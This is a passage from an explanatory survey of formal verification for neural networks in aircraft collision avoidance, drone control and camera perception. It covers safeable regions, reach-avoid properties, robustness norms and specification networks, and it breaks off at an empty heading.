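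Collisions become much more common when the intruder can turn. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) varied all the speeds, headings and distances at equal altitude. They got about 8 collisions per million simulations when the intruder flew straight and roughly 400 to 600 when it turned steadily. These figures treat the published rates as percentages, since a million runs cannot produce a rate below one in a million. They also proposed variants with position errors of 100 feet, inexact turns and delays of up to a quarter of a second. At the time, they believed that verification tools could not handle the full problem even without these complications.

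### Safeable regions

Properties of single advisories can together ensure safety if they are derived from the physics. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) derives them this way for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that tells pilots to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine advisories and nine networks, one for each previous advisory. In this system, a near mid-air collision also requires a vertical distance under 100 feet.

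Suppose the system advises a climb of at least w feet per second to an aircraft that is currently climbing at v, and the pilot accelerates upwards at a. After t seconds, the aircraft has gained

vt + at²/2 feet while it is still accelerating, and wt − (w − v)²/(2a) feet once it has reached w.

An aircraft in level flight that must climb at 1,500 feet per minute (w = 25), and accelerates at a quarter of gravity to do so, climbs about 211 feet in ten seconds. If the intruder flies level and arrives at that moment, its position is safe if it is less than 111 feet above the aircraft's present altitude. All safe positions together form the *safe region* of the advisory.

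This requirement is too strict, because it assumes that the system never changes its advice. Julian and colleagues therefore use *safeable* regions, an idea from earlier work on the lookup table. An advisory is safeable if the aircraft can follow it for one second, in either of the most extreme ways it permits, and still escape afterwards with the strongest available climb or descent. If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an intruder that starts in the safeable region never causes a collision. What the network must satisfy is then a property of a single run:

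for all x, if some advisory is safeable at x, then the network's advisory at x is safeable

A verifier can't handle the curved boundaries of these regions, so they are replaced with straight lines, which always err towards counting more positions as unsafe. Julian and colleagues split the regions into 42,032 queries, and the verifier found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.4%. In about two thirds of these, the network's advisory was "clear of conflict", sometimes with a collision only seconds away.

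Others come from the property itself. In some situations the aircraft must either climb or descend, and the region where it is too late to climb meets the region where it is too late to descend at a single point. To satisfy the property, the network must switch from one advisory to the other exactly at that point, but a trained network will always be slightly off. Julian and colleagues propose a weaker version, *safeable2*, which checks the network only where at least two advisories are safeable. This gives the network some room to switch, but it also excludes the situations with only one way to escape, where a mistake matters most.

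Genin, Papusha and colleagues tried a similar idea in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, with an intruder that actively tries to hit the aircraft but cannot accelerate as hard. They divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cubes and found that only 185,000 were critical, meaning that the aircraft can still avoid a collision but a wrong action may lead to one. They proved their small network safe in 21,400 of these, and over 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube, so random tests would seldom reach the states where a wrong action matters.

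### Small drones: fragile networks in a safe loop

With ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones, the mismatch between network and loop is reversed. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues trained 50 networks on the table from an early prototype and first tested them for local robustness, the requirement that small changes in the input do not change the advisory. The median network passed on 99.7% of the tested volume and the worst on 67%, and every network failed somewhere.

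They then checked the closed loop by working forwards in time. Their method divides the possible situations into cells, uses a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and marks every cell the aircraft could reach a second later. If the marked cells never include a collision, the system is safe. The method can mark too many cells but never too few, so a proof holds for the original networks, while a failure may be a false alarm. The result was inconclusive with 6.9 million cells, but with 34.6 million, Irfan and colleagues proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,000 feet apart horizontally when vertical separation runs out. For the original table, the same analysis could guarantee only 781 feet.

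So the faults in single advisories did not add up to a collision, presumably because later advisories corrected them. The margin disappears quickly, though. If turn rates can be wrong by 0.1 degrees per second, the guaranteed distance for the networks falls to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees it is 475, which is below the limit, so the proof fails. (It fails for the table too, at 280.)

The speeds are a bigger restriction. The proof covers only a drone flying at exactly 186 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 142. Bak and Tran's results suggest that a proof for one pair of speeds may be little evidence of safety at others. They proved in about a minute that the rounded ACAS Xu system is safe at 200 and 185 feet per second, but aircraft using the same networks can collide at other speeds.

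### Quadrotors

A collision-avoidance network chooses among a few advisories. A controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, outputs the forces and torques themselves, many times a second. The usual requirements for such controllers are *reach-avoid* properties. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, define them for a goal set G, unsafe states A(t) and a time limit T:

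- Reach: for every starting state, there is a time t ≤ T at which the drone is in G.
- Avoid: for every starting state and every time t ≤ T, the drone is not in A(t).

The main public test of such properties is ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" in verifying closed loops. In its quadrotor benchmark, a network with three hidden layers of 64 units controls a drone with twelve state variables. The drone starts with each position coordinate within 0.4 metres of zero and each velocity component at most 0.4 metres per second. Within five seconds it must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and stay there.

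*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results. The tool CORA proved the property in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach needed 58 minutes, after splitting the starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could not decide the property, and succeeded only when each of the six starting ranges was a hundred times narrower, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume. The competition used the same twelve benchmarks in 2025, and the set of solved cases has hardly changed since. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons.

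The result also depends on how one models time. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the continuous motion with discrete steps and built a tool, CLIPPER, that computes bounds through the network and the physics together. CLIPPER handled 10 of the 12 cases they took from the 2025 competition, more than any other tool they tested, but none of the tools could prove the quadrotor property in discrete time. One of them, CORA, does prove it in continuous time. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved a property of a pendulum whose controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, treated the same controller as acting continuously and found that the property fails.

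ARCH-COMP also has a closed-loop version of VerticalCAS, in which the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending. The aircraft must not come within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude during the first ten seconds. Of the four rates of descent that Sasaki and colleagues list, this property holds for the two slowest if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations, but only for the slowest if the pilot always picks the worst one. A violation is not yet a near mid-air collision, because the two aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the ten seconds end.

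The quadrotor property covers only five seconds of flight. *Stability* properties have no time limit. They require the drone to return to a target state, such as a steady hover, and remain near it forever. The standard proof uses a *Lyapunov function* V, which works like a measure of energy. V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every possible motion. A drone that starts where V ≤ c can then never leave that region, as long as the whole region lies inside the area checked. Verifying the decrease at each state is enough, so the proof doesn't have to follow whole flights.

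The models are still simple. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane, stays within 0.75 metres of its target in each direction, and has a controller with two layers of eight units. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) adds wind to a similar model, but the wind's force is less than a thousandth of gravity. Researchers also do not always manage to verify a property with no time limit. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) starts from such a property, for a drone modelled on a gliding seed, but falls back on a version in which the drone reaches the region around its intended path within a finite time. Another approach is to train the controller for the property from the start, as *Learning Verifiable Control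 Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) does with reach-avoid properties for a quadrotor model.

### No collisions, or fewer collisions?

A single possible collision violates Bak and Tran's property, however unlikely it is. Developers of collision-avoidance systems usually compare how many near mid-air collisions occur in a large set of simulated encounters with and without the system. The two criteria can give very different results. In simulations by Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, the final ACAS Xu networks did slightly better than the table they were trained to approximate, but a prototype of the same design violates Bak and Tran's property.

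The tail chase is the best argument for the absolute standard. A system can reduce the total number of collisions and still cause some that would never have happened without it, and these are not visible in the total. Bak and Tran also point out that when a collision occurs in a simulation with noisy sensors, it is hard to tell whether the noise or the system was responsible. A counterexample under ideal conditions removes this doubt and often points to a repair, such as a longer range or a better treatment of angles.

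No network can guarantee zero collisions without assumptions about the intruder. Bak and Tran acknowledge that an intruder that is faster than the drone and steers towards it will hit it, whatever the network advises. Most of these proofs rely on the generous assumption that the intruder flies straight.

Collision avoidance is also only the last of several protections. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier ones. Flight planning keeps eastbound and westbound traffic at different altitudes, and controllers or pilots then keep aircraft apart. Jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. TCAS, the system airliners carry today, cuts the risk of collision by an estimated factor of eight when one of the two aircraft has it. TCAS would fail a zero-collision requirement on those same simulated encounters,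 but few people would remove it for that reason.

Safety must also be balanced against other aims. A system that advised an early, sharp turn for every distant aircraft might prevent more collisions, but pilots who get too many needless alerts stop trusting them. TCAS already has this problem in busy airspace, according to Katz, Moss and colleagues. It also gives no alert when the other aircraft's position is very uncertain, which is sensible on average but occasionally the wrong choice.

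The relative measure seems better for deciding whether to install a system, provided that the simulated encounters resemble real traffic. That assumption is safer for airliners, which have decades of records, than for new kinds of drones. The absolute property is much better for finding faults before installation, as the comparison with random simulation shows.

An intermediate requirement would be that the system never turns a harmless encounter into a near mid-air collision. This is a hyperproperty, because it compares a flight with the advisories to the same flight without them. The tail chase and the fast drone would violate it, but the late turn and the slow intruder would not, because in those cases the aircraft were going to come too close anyway. Even this requirement could not hold if the intruder is free to turn, since it may happen to turn into the path of any aircraft trying to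 avoid it.

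## What does a robustness property say, and what does it miss?

Nobody has a formula over pixels that identifies stop signs, so researchers usually verify *local robustness* for image classifiers, which means that no small change to one given image alters its class. A correct proof of this can still leave out most of the changes a sign undergoes on a real road.

### The formula and the distance

For an image x and a radius ε, local robustness is:

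for all x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε then class(x′) = class(x)

The precondition picks out a *ball*, meaning all images within distance ε of x. The verifier searches this ball for an image on which some other class scores at least as high as the original one. Such an image is an *adversarial example*. (Face networks that return an embedding have no class to keep constant, so they need a different formula.)

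The content of the property depends on how one measures distance. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe four common measures, called norms. Take a grey image of three by three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. One change brightens a single pixel by 30, and another brightens all nine pixels by 10:

| Norm | What it measures | One pixel by 30 | Nine pixels by 10 |
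|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of changed pixels | 1 | 9 |
| L1 | Sum of the changes | 30 | 90 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 30 | 30 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 30 | 10 |

L2 treats the two changes as equally large. An L∞ ball of radius 10 contains only the second altered image, and an L0 ball of radius 1 contains only the first. L0 therefore suits a small patch added to a picture, while L∞ suits faint noise all over it. Most verification work uses L∞. One practical advantage is that its ball is a box in which each pixel stays between two limits, which verifiers accept directly.

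Even a small ball contains too many images to test exhaustively. A colour image of 30 by 30 pixels has 2,700 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move up or down by one level, the ball contains up to 3²⁷⁰⁰ images, a number with 1,289 digits.

### Why it became the usual property

Local robustness can be specified without defining a stop sign. A person labels one photograph, and the property requires the network to give the same label to every image within a chosen radius of it. A short script can therefore turn a dataset of 50,000 labelled images into 50,000 properties. Writing the ten ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, required people who understood the system.

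Researchers also had a real fault to look for, because they had found that accurate classifiers could fail after input changes too slight for a person to notice. Meng and colleagues call robustness the most discussed property of neural networks and survey 39 works on verifying it.

"Robustness" covers several different requirements. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, found no consensus on what robustness to attacks means. Their general definition leaves open which altered inputs are admissible, how far they may be from the original, and what change in the output counts as a failure.

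### Five points, five distances

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness on one of the ACAS Xu networks, where the "class" is the advisory. They chose five arbitrary inputs and tried L∞ radii of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1 around each. The property held at every radius for three of the inputs, but only at 0.01 and 0.025 for the other two.

Proofs became much slower as the radius grew. At one input, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and about four hours for 0.1. Finding a counterexample can be quick even in a large ball, and one search took 2 seconds.

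Katz and colleagues note that robustness varies between inputs, so people will have to set an acceptable threshold for each one. The radius is probably measured on the network's own input scale, where 0.1 is about a tenth of each input's range. If so, the intruder may be 6,000 feet nearer, 36 degrees further round and 120 feet per second faster, all at once. The right advice could easily differ between two such situations, so a failure of robustness at 0.1 is not necessarily a fault in the network. Robustness had seemed attractive because it required no knowledge of where the advice should change, but people need that knowledge to set the threshold.

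### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

*Global robustness* would remove the choice of central points by covering every pair of inputs:

for all x and x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε then class(x) = class(x′)

No classifier that uses at least two classes can satisfy this on a connected input space, however small ε is. The proof is short:

1. Take an input a of class A and an input b of class B.
2. Mark points along the line from a to b, close enough together that neighbours are at most ε apart.
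3. The first point has class A and the last does not, so somewhere along the line the class changes between two neighbours.
4. Those two neighbours are at most ε apart and have different classes, which breaks the property.

For images, the path from a to b can be a straight line, because every blend of two images is also an image. In a connected space of another shape, the path may have to bend, but it is still possible to get from a to b in steps of at most ε.

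Each pixel of a stop-sign photograph differs by at most 255 levels from the same pixel in a speed-limit photograph. We can therefore turn the first photograph into the second in 255 steps, each changing any pixel by at most one level, and at least one step must change the class. This is true of any classifier that gives the two photographs different labels, including a perfect one or a person who has to pick one label for every picture.

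Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result and illustrate it with a classifier with one input. Its training data put 0, 0.3 and 0.4 in one class and 0.7 and 1 in the other. The trained classifier gets all five right and switches class at about 0.6946. It is robust around the training point 0.7 for any radius below 0.0054, but it is not robust around the switching point for any radius.

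Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that competition results declaring networks robust are "necessarily incorrect", because the organisers test only sampled images. That is too strong, since a proof about one photograph remains true of that photograph. The mistake is to treat it as a statement about the classifier in general. One could also object that the failures occur at inputs no camera will ever record, such as a half-and-half blend of two signs. Izza and Marques-Silva reply that any estimate of which inputs will occur is based on a negligible fraction of the possible ones, and that it can assign strange inputs a low probability but not rule them out.

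### Bounded scores and an "abstain" class

Katz and colleagues avoid the impossibility by restricting the scores instead of the class. For any two inputs within the radius, each score may differ by at most a fixed amount. This is possible because scores can change gradually over many steps. But Izza and Marques-Silva point out that a tiny change in the scores can still change the class. If two classes score 0.51 and 0.49, a change of 0.02 in each can swap them. The class is certain to stay the same only where the top class leads by more than twice the permitted change.

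*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) includes a confidence threshold in the property. The class must stay the same only for inputs that the network classifies with at least that confidence, and the verifier looks for the lowest threshold for which this holds. A "targeted" version forbids only certain misclassifications, so designers can allow a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

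The other repair is to add a class, "abstain", for inputs too close to a boundary. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) calls a network globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class or at least one of them gets "abstain". The walk from a to b must then cross a strip of abstentions at least ε wide.

Their network uses a bound on how fast each class's score can change to determine when to abstain. Suppose the best class scores 8, the second scores 5, and neither score can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.5, the first can fall to 7 and the second can rise to 6, so the first class stays ahead and the network returns it. If the second class starts at 6.5, it can rise to 7.5 and overtake the first, so the network abstains. Checking a radius of ε/2 is enough to guarantee that two inputs ε apart never get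 different definite classes. If the network abstains on neither input, their midpoint must have the same class as each of them, so both inputs have the same class.

A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so Leino and colleagues count only the test images that the network classifies correctly and with a guarantee. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they reached 63% of the test images with an L2 radius of 1.58. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of this size can turn two pixels from black to white or shift all 784 by about 6%.

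*Playing it Safe* (2019) describes a trade-off in letting a classifier abstain. A wider abstain region catches more adversarial examples, but it also rejects more natural images that the classifier would have got right. In a car, abstaining at a stop sign is safe only if another part of the system then responds appropriately.

### The property on traffic signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark is a common test for sign classifiers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes it as a set of more than 50,000 photographs of signs in 43 classes, taken in varying light and weather. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan proposed a verification benchmark based on it, which Ladner and colleagues include. It has three *binary* networks, whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 so that they can run on small, low-power hardware. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan picked three random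 test images and L∞ radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale. That makes 45 cases, each with an eight-minute limit.

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023) reports that four of the seven verifiers in the 2023 competition each solved between 6 and 36 of these 45 cases. A case counts as solved if the verifier either proves the property or finds a counterexample, so these counts measure the verifiers' performance rather than the networks' safety.

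For other small photographs, Ladner and colleagues give recent figures for networks trained specifically to be robust. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of object and TinyImageNet has 200. The table shows the better network for each radius, judged by the share of images in the last column:

| Dataset | L∞ radius, in brightness levels | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
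| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Eight levels are about 3% of the brightness range. Even at that radius, the verifier proves the network robust for barely a third of the images, and the network misclassifies over 40% of the unchanged images. Some proofs are missing because the verifier reached its 1,000-second time limit, which happened in 5% of the cases across the six networks in this test.

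Even if a verifier proved every case, the network could still be wrong, because the formula only compares the class of x′ with the class of the central image x. The weakest of the three sign networks misclassifies about 18% of the German test images. It may well be locally robust around some of them, and a proof would then establish that it gives the wrong answer throughout the ball. The property can instead require the true label, but this still depends on a person having labelled the photograph correctly.

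No one has settled how large the *radius* should be, either. Meng and colleagues point out that a very small radius reveals little about the network, while a very large one includes images that deserve a different label. For traffic signs, the same radius can be too small in daylight and too large at dusk. In daylight, black digits on a white sign may differ from the background by 200 brightness levels, and a change of 15 is barely visible. At dusk, the digits might have a brightness of 40 and the background 70. Raising the digits by 15 and lowering the background by 15 brings both to 55, which erases the number. The property still requires the classifier to read "50", which no sensible classifier should do.

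*Harmless changes often lie outside the ball.* Brightening the whole image by 20 levels exceeds the largest radius in the benchmark. Moving a sign sideways by one pixel changes some pixels along its edges from black to white, an L∞ distance of perhaps 200. A slight rotation has the same effect. Thick fog changes many pixels by far more than 15 levels. A white sticker on a dark part of a sign does the same to the pixels it covers, although its L0 distance may be small.

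Differences between countries are larger still. The most accurate of the three networks classifies 96.5% of the German signs correctly, but only 88.2% of the Belgian signs and 81.5% of the Chinese signs from the shared classes. This drop in accuracy occurs without an attacker, and a proof about small balls around German photographs does not cover it.

*A small change can also alter the meaning.* Closing the left side of the 3 turns "30" into "80", which may take only a dozen pixels in a small image. An L0 ball of that size around a 30 sign therefore contains a legible 80 sign, and a classifier that reads both signs correctly violates the robustness property.

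Finally, local robustness counts all misclassifications equally as violations. Seshia and colleagues stress that some matter more than others, depending on the system around the network. For example, reading a 70 speed limit as 80 is usually less dangerous than reading a stop sign as a right-of-way sign.

Object detectors need a more complicated formula because they return many boxes instead of one class. The competition's example is a reduced version of the detector YOLOv2. It divides a 52-by-52-pixel image into 169 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 845 in all. The property, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, requires that under every permitted change at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. It does not forbid additional boxes around objects that are not there, and an automatic braking system could react to those too. It also takes the object in the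 original image as given and does not define what the network should have detected.

### Rotation, camera movement and weather

A natural remedy is to replace the ball with the changes that really happen. For rotation by up to 30 degrees, the property becomes:

for every angle t between −30° and 30°, class(rotate(x, t)) = class(x)

A rotation property has one variable, the angle, instead of thousands, but it is harder to verify than that suggests. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) explains that pixel values do not change linearly with the angle. For example, a pixel darkens and then brightens again as a dark edge passes over it. Many methods therefore enclose all the rotated images in a larger, simpler set, so verification may fail because of an image that no rotation produces.

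The competition's MetaRoom benchmark uses this approach for a moving camera. It starts from a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor objects and computes the picture from each nearby camera position. The lowest and highest values that each pixel takes across these pictures define the box given to the verifier. The permitted movements are smaller than those that engine vibration causes in a car's camera. For example, the camera may move a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or rotate by 0.00025 degrees.

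Snow and fog have no simple formula at all. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the missing formula with a second network. This *generative model* G learns from examples how a kind of change looks. It takes the original image x and a short list of numbers z, and returns an altered image G(x, z). The property is then:

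for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ, class(G(x, z)) = the correct label of x

The verifier joins the two networks together and treats them as one whose input is z. Wu and colleagues use a street sign under varying amounts of snow as an illustration, but their experiments are on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They took 100 images that an ordinary classifier gets right and counted how many they could prove robust. Some of the results:

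| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The radius δ is a distance in the generative model's internal coordinates, which the method rescales for every image. This means 0.5 of fog and 0.5 of blur are not comparable amounts, so we cannot conclude that fog is more dangerous than blur. Choosing a radius is also harder in this respect, because δ does not even correspond to a number of brightness levels, let alone to metres of visibility.

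The approach does help with training. In another test on digits, Wu and colleagues proved 62% of images robust at δ = 0.1 for an ordinary classifier, 74% for one trained against small pixel changes, and 87% for one trained on examples of the variation itself. The last classifier lost almost no accuracy on normal images.

Yuan and colleagues extend the method to rain, artistic styles and changes such as closing a person's eyes. They train the generative model so that each kind of change corresponds to a straight line in its internal coordinates, with the original image at one end and the strongest permitted change at the other. Verifying a line takes much less computation than verifying a ball in many dimensions. To learn rain, the model needs a set of sunny photographs and a set of rainy ones, which do not have to show the same places. They apply the method to a network that predicts the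 steering angle from dashboard camera images.

Yuan and colleagues call their verification complete, and it can be, relative to the generative model. It covers all the rain that the model can generate, but real rain may look different. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the generative model, but they point out that when verification fails, a person can inspect the counterexample image and judge whether the classifier misclassified a clear image or the generative model produced an unrealistic one. A successful proof produces no image to inspect, so it could go unnoticed that the generative model never learned to generate heavy fog.

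### Robustness over scenes

Seshia and colleagues propose *semantic robustness*, which measures similarity between scenes instead of images. In terms of their scene description s and rendering procedure R, the property is:

for all s and s′, if s and s′ are similar then f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)) are similar

Moving the sun by a few degrees now counts as a small change even if it alters every pixel, while replacing a 30 sign with an 80 sign counts as a large one even if it alters only a dozen. The impossibility proof may also no longer apply. If the description includes the type of sign, and only scenes with the same sign count as similar, then no series of small steps leads from a stop sign to a speed limit. The space of scenes is then split into separate parts, and the classifier is allowed to change its answer between them. The difficulty returns when the correct answer depends on a continuous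 quantity, such as the distance to a pedestrian the car may need to brake for. The answer has to change at some distance, and two almost identical scenes will lie on either side of it.

A scene description also contains the right answer, so the property no longer needs to be centred on a labelled photograph. It could require the network to output "stop" for every scene that contains a stop sign. But this works only if the image still contains the necessary information. If snow may cover a sign completely, a stop sign and a speed limit sign of the same shape can produce identical images, and no network can classify both correctly. Whoever writes the property must therefore decide how much snow to allow. Seshia and colleagues leave both the scene features and the meaning of "similar" open, because much work remains on describing and rendering scenes.

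## How can one specify what a camera network should detect?

An automatic braking system needs its camera network to have a property like this:

for all images x, if x shows a pedestrian ahead, then f(x) reports a pedestrian

The second half is easy to formalise because it concerns the network's output. The first half is hard because nobody has a formula over pixels for pedestrians, obstacles or stop signs. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues point out in *CAMUS* that such a formula would have to allow for all weather, lighting and camera angles.

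*Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) explains that a second sensor can confirm a pedestrian whom the camera reports, but a pedestrian the camera misses goes unnoticed. The word "pedestrian" also needs qualifying, since a person standing behind another person matters less for braking. No output can be counted as wrong until someone decides which objects the network must classify. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) ask whether it should have to classify every object within range of the lidar (a laser distance sensor), or only objects above a certain size in pixels.

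Researchers have tried various substitutes for the missing formula, all of which a computer can evaluate. Any result then depends on how well the substitute matches real pedestrians.

### Writing the property over a simulator's settings

A driving simulator draws a pedestrian because its settings call for one. If s stands for these settings and R(s) for the resulting image, the property becomes:

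for all s, if s places a pedestrian ahead, then f(R(s)) reports a pedestrian

Unlike semantic robustness, this property compares the output with the scene itself. Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose an even stronger version, in which a perception network p must recover the settings from the image to within a tolerance ε:

for all s, ‖s − p(R(s))‖ ≤ ε

Engineers can leave out settings that don't matter for driving, such as image noise. A separate module then computes the driving command from the recovered settings, so its inputs have a clear physical meaning, as those of ACAS Xu do. Engineers could prove the property of p once and check the driving module separately against each country's traffic rules. However, they can no longer train perception and control together as a single network, and Girard-Satabin and colleagues concede that joint training often works better.

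One test of the idea used tiny black-and-white images in which every white pixel is an obstacle. The network must output "change direction" if an obstacle is in the bottom half. For images of 3 by 3 pixels, the general-purpose solver Z3 took 0.04 seconds to prove that the network never misses such an obstacle. It took 30 seconds at 5 by 5 and just over seven minutes at 7 by 7. None of the three other solvers finished the largest size within an hour.

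It is unclear how many images the last proof covers. Girard-Satabin and colleagues count 19,650 possible images at 7 by 7 pixels, the number of ways to place at most three obstacles. A computer could run the network on all of those. But the constraint they publish for the solver requires only that each pixel be black or white, which allows about 560 trillion (2⁴⁹) images, too many to test one by one.

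The experiment avoids the hard part, which is translating a simulator into logic. Its property, "there is a white pixel in the bottom half", is already a formula over pixels, so it did not need a simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues had not yet found a way to do the translation. For a realistic simulator, this would mean describing how it renders light, shadow and texture in a form that a verifier can handle.

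A proof over all simulator settings would cover only the pedestrians the simulator can draw. If it only draws people standing or walking, the proof would not cover a person who has fallen over in the road. Girard-Satabin and colleagues require that the images look real and that the settings cover diverse enough situations, but they have no formal test for either. They mention a fatal crash in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination that a human test designer is unlikely to have thought of. The proof would include that combination automatically, provided that the simulator has white trucks and bright skies and that its camera loses contrast as a real one does.

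### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, define a stop sign as whatever a second network recognises as one. They call this second network g a *specification network*. For a driving network f, the property is:

for all x, if g(x) = "stop sign" then f(x) = "decelerate"

Both halves now concern the outputs of networks, which verifiers can already handle. The verifier feeds the same unknown image to f and g and searches for an image that g accepts but f does not brake for. Xie and colleagues added this to Marabou, an existing verifier, without major changes to its core.

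They tested a simpler property on the first ten classes of the German traffic-sign benchmark, with images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. For each class, they trained a small network g that recognises only that class, and required f to output the class whenever g recognises it. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For networks that read handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out.

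The traffic-sign result is surprisingly good, because the property covers all possible images of that size, nearly all of which are noise, and f must agree with g on every image that g accepts. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution explains the result. Another possible explanation is that g accepts very few images. The property requires nothing of f on images that g rejects, so if g rejected every image, any network would satisfy it.

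If g misses a faded stop sign, the property allows f to drive past it. If g mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, the verifier reports a violation even though f was right not to brake. Errors that f and g share are the most dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody learns of the problem. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f's, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or inspection bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could publish reference networks.

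A network g that is good enough to define stop signs might still be unsuitable for driving the car, because it is too slow for the car's computer or can recognise only stop signs. A large, accurate g also makes verification harder, because the verifier has to analyse both networks at once. In the traffic-sign experiment, g had 15 hidden units and f, the network under test, had 36. An inspection body would want g to be much better than f, but present verifiers can't handle that.

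A specification network can also define which images count as realistic. Xie and colleagues use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images accurately only if they resemble its training data, so the precondition "the reconstruction differs from the input image x by at most ε" excludes noise. They used this to check whether digit classifiers are always confident in their answers. The counterexamples looked like random noise until they added the autoencoder, after which they looked like digits and were far more useful for repairing the network.

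### Steering images made from eight numbers

The substitute can also be a generative model, like those that add snow or fog to photographs in robustness tests. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a generative model to produce the whole view from the car.

They recorded front-camera images and steering commands on a simulated track and trained a model with two halves. The encoder compresses an image of 80 by 64 pixels into eight numbers, z, and the decoder D turns eight numbers back into an image. If F is the controller that computes the steering from an image, the properties have this form:

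for all z in C, F(D(z)) lies in A

A is a range of steering values, negative for left and positive for right. C is a region in the space of the eight numbers that represents a kind of situation, such as "the road bends right". Parameshwaran and Wang construct C by encoding many images of that kind, keeping the points close to the average and taking the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them.

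The two safety properties forbid the controller from steering right on left-turn images and left on right-turn images. Three performance properties require the steering to stay within the range each image belongs to: −0.4 to −0.1, −0.1 to 0.1, or 0.1 to 0.4. The safety properties are lenient, since a controller that always drives straight satisfies both, though it would fail two of the performance properties.

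Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers, first on regions built from clean images and then on regions that also included altered ones:

| Images | Properties that held, NvidiaNet | Properties that held, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 80–120% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 60–140% | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Brightness 50–150% | not tested | 3 of 5 |
| Blur over 1–2 pixels | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
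| Blur over 3–4 pixels | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Blur over 5–6 pixels | not tested | 5 of 5 |

Nearly all the proofs took less than a second. For the two safety properties under changed brightness, a direct check with a range for every pixel took about ten times as long, because it has 5,120 inputs instead of eight.

The meaning of the results depends on how right-turn images are identified. The formal definition counts an image as a right turn if F itself steers right. This is close to circular, because if the controller wrongly steered right at a left-hand bend, the bend would count as a right turn and the error would not violate the property. The proof would then show only that the controller behaves consistently across the region. Parameshwaran and Wang also describe the labels as steering commands recorded from the simulator's autopilot, which would be an independent standard.

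The proof also covers only images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a camera image with its reconstruction changes the steering by only about 1%. They keep only the points close to the average, so unusual views are the most likely to fall outside the region. The proof does not address pedestrians, because the images were prepared to show little more than lane markings. Specifying pedestrian detection this way would require finding the region of z that corresponds to a pedestrian ahead, and there may not be a simple one.

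### No worse than a human observer

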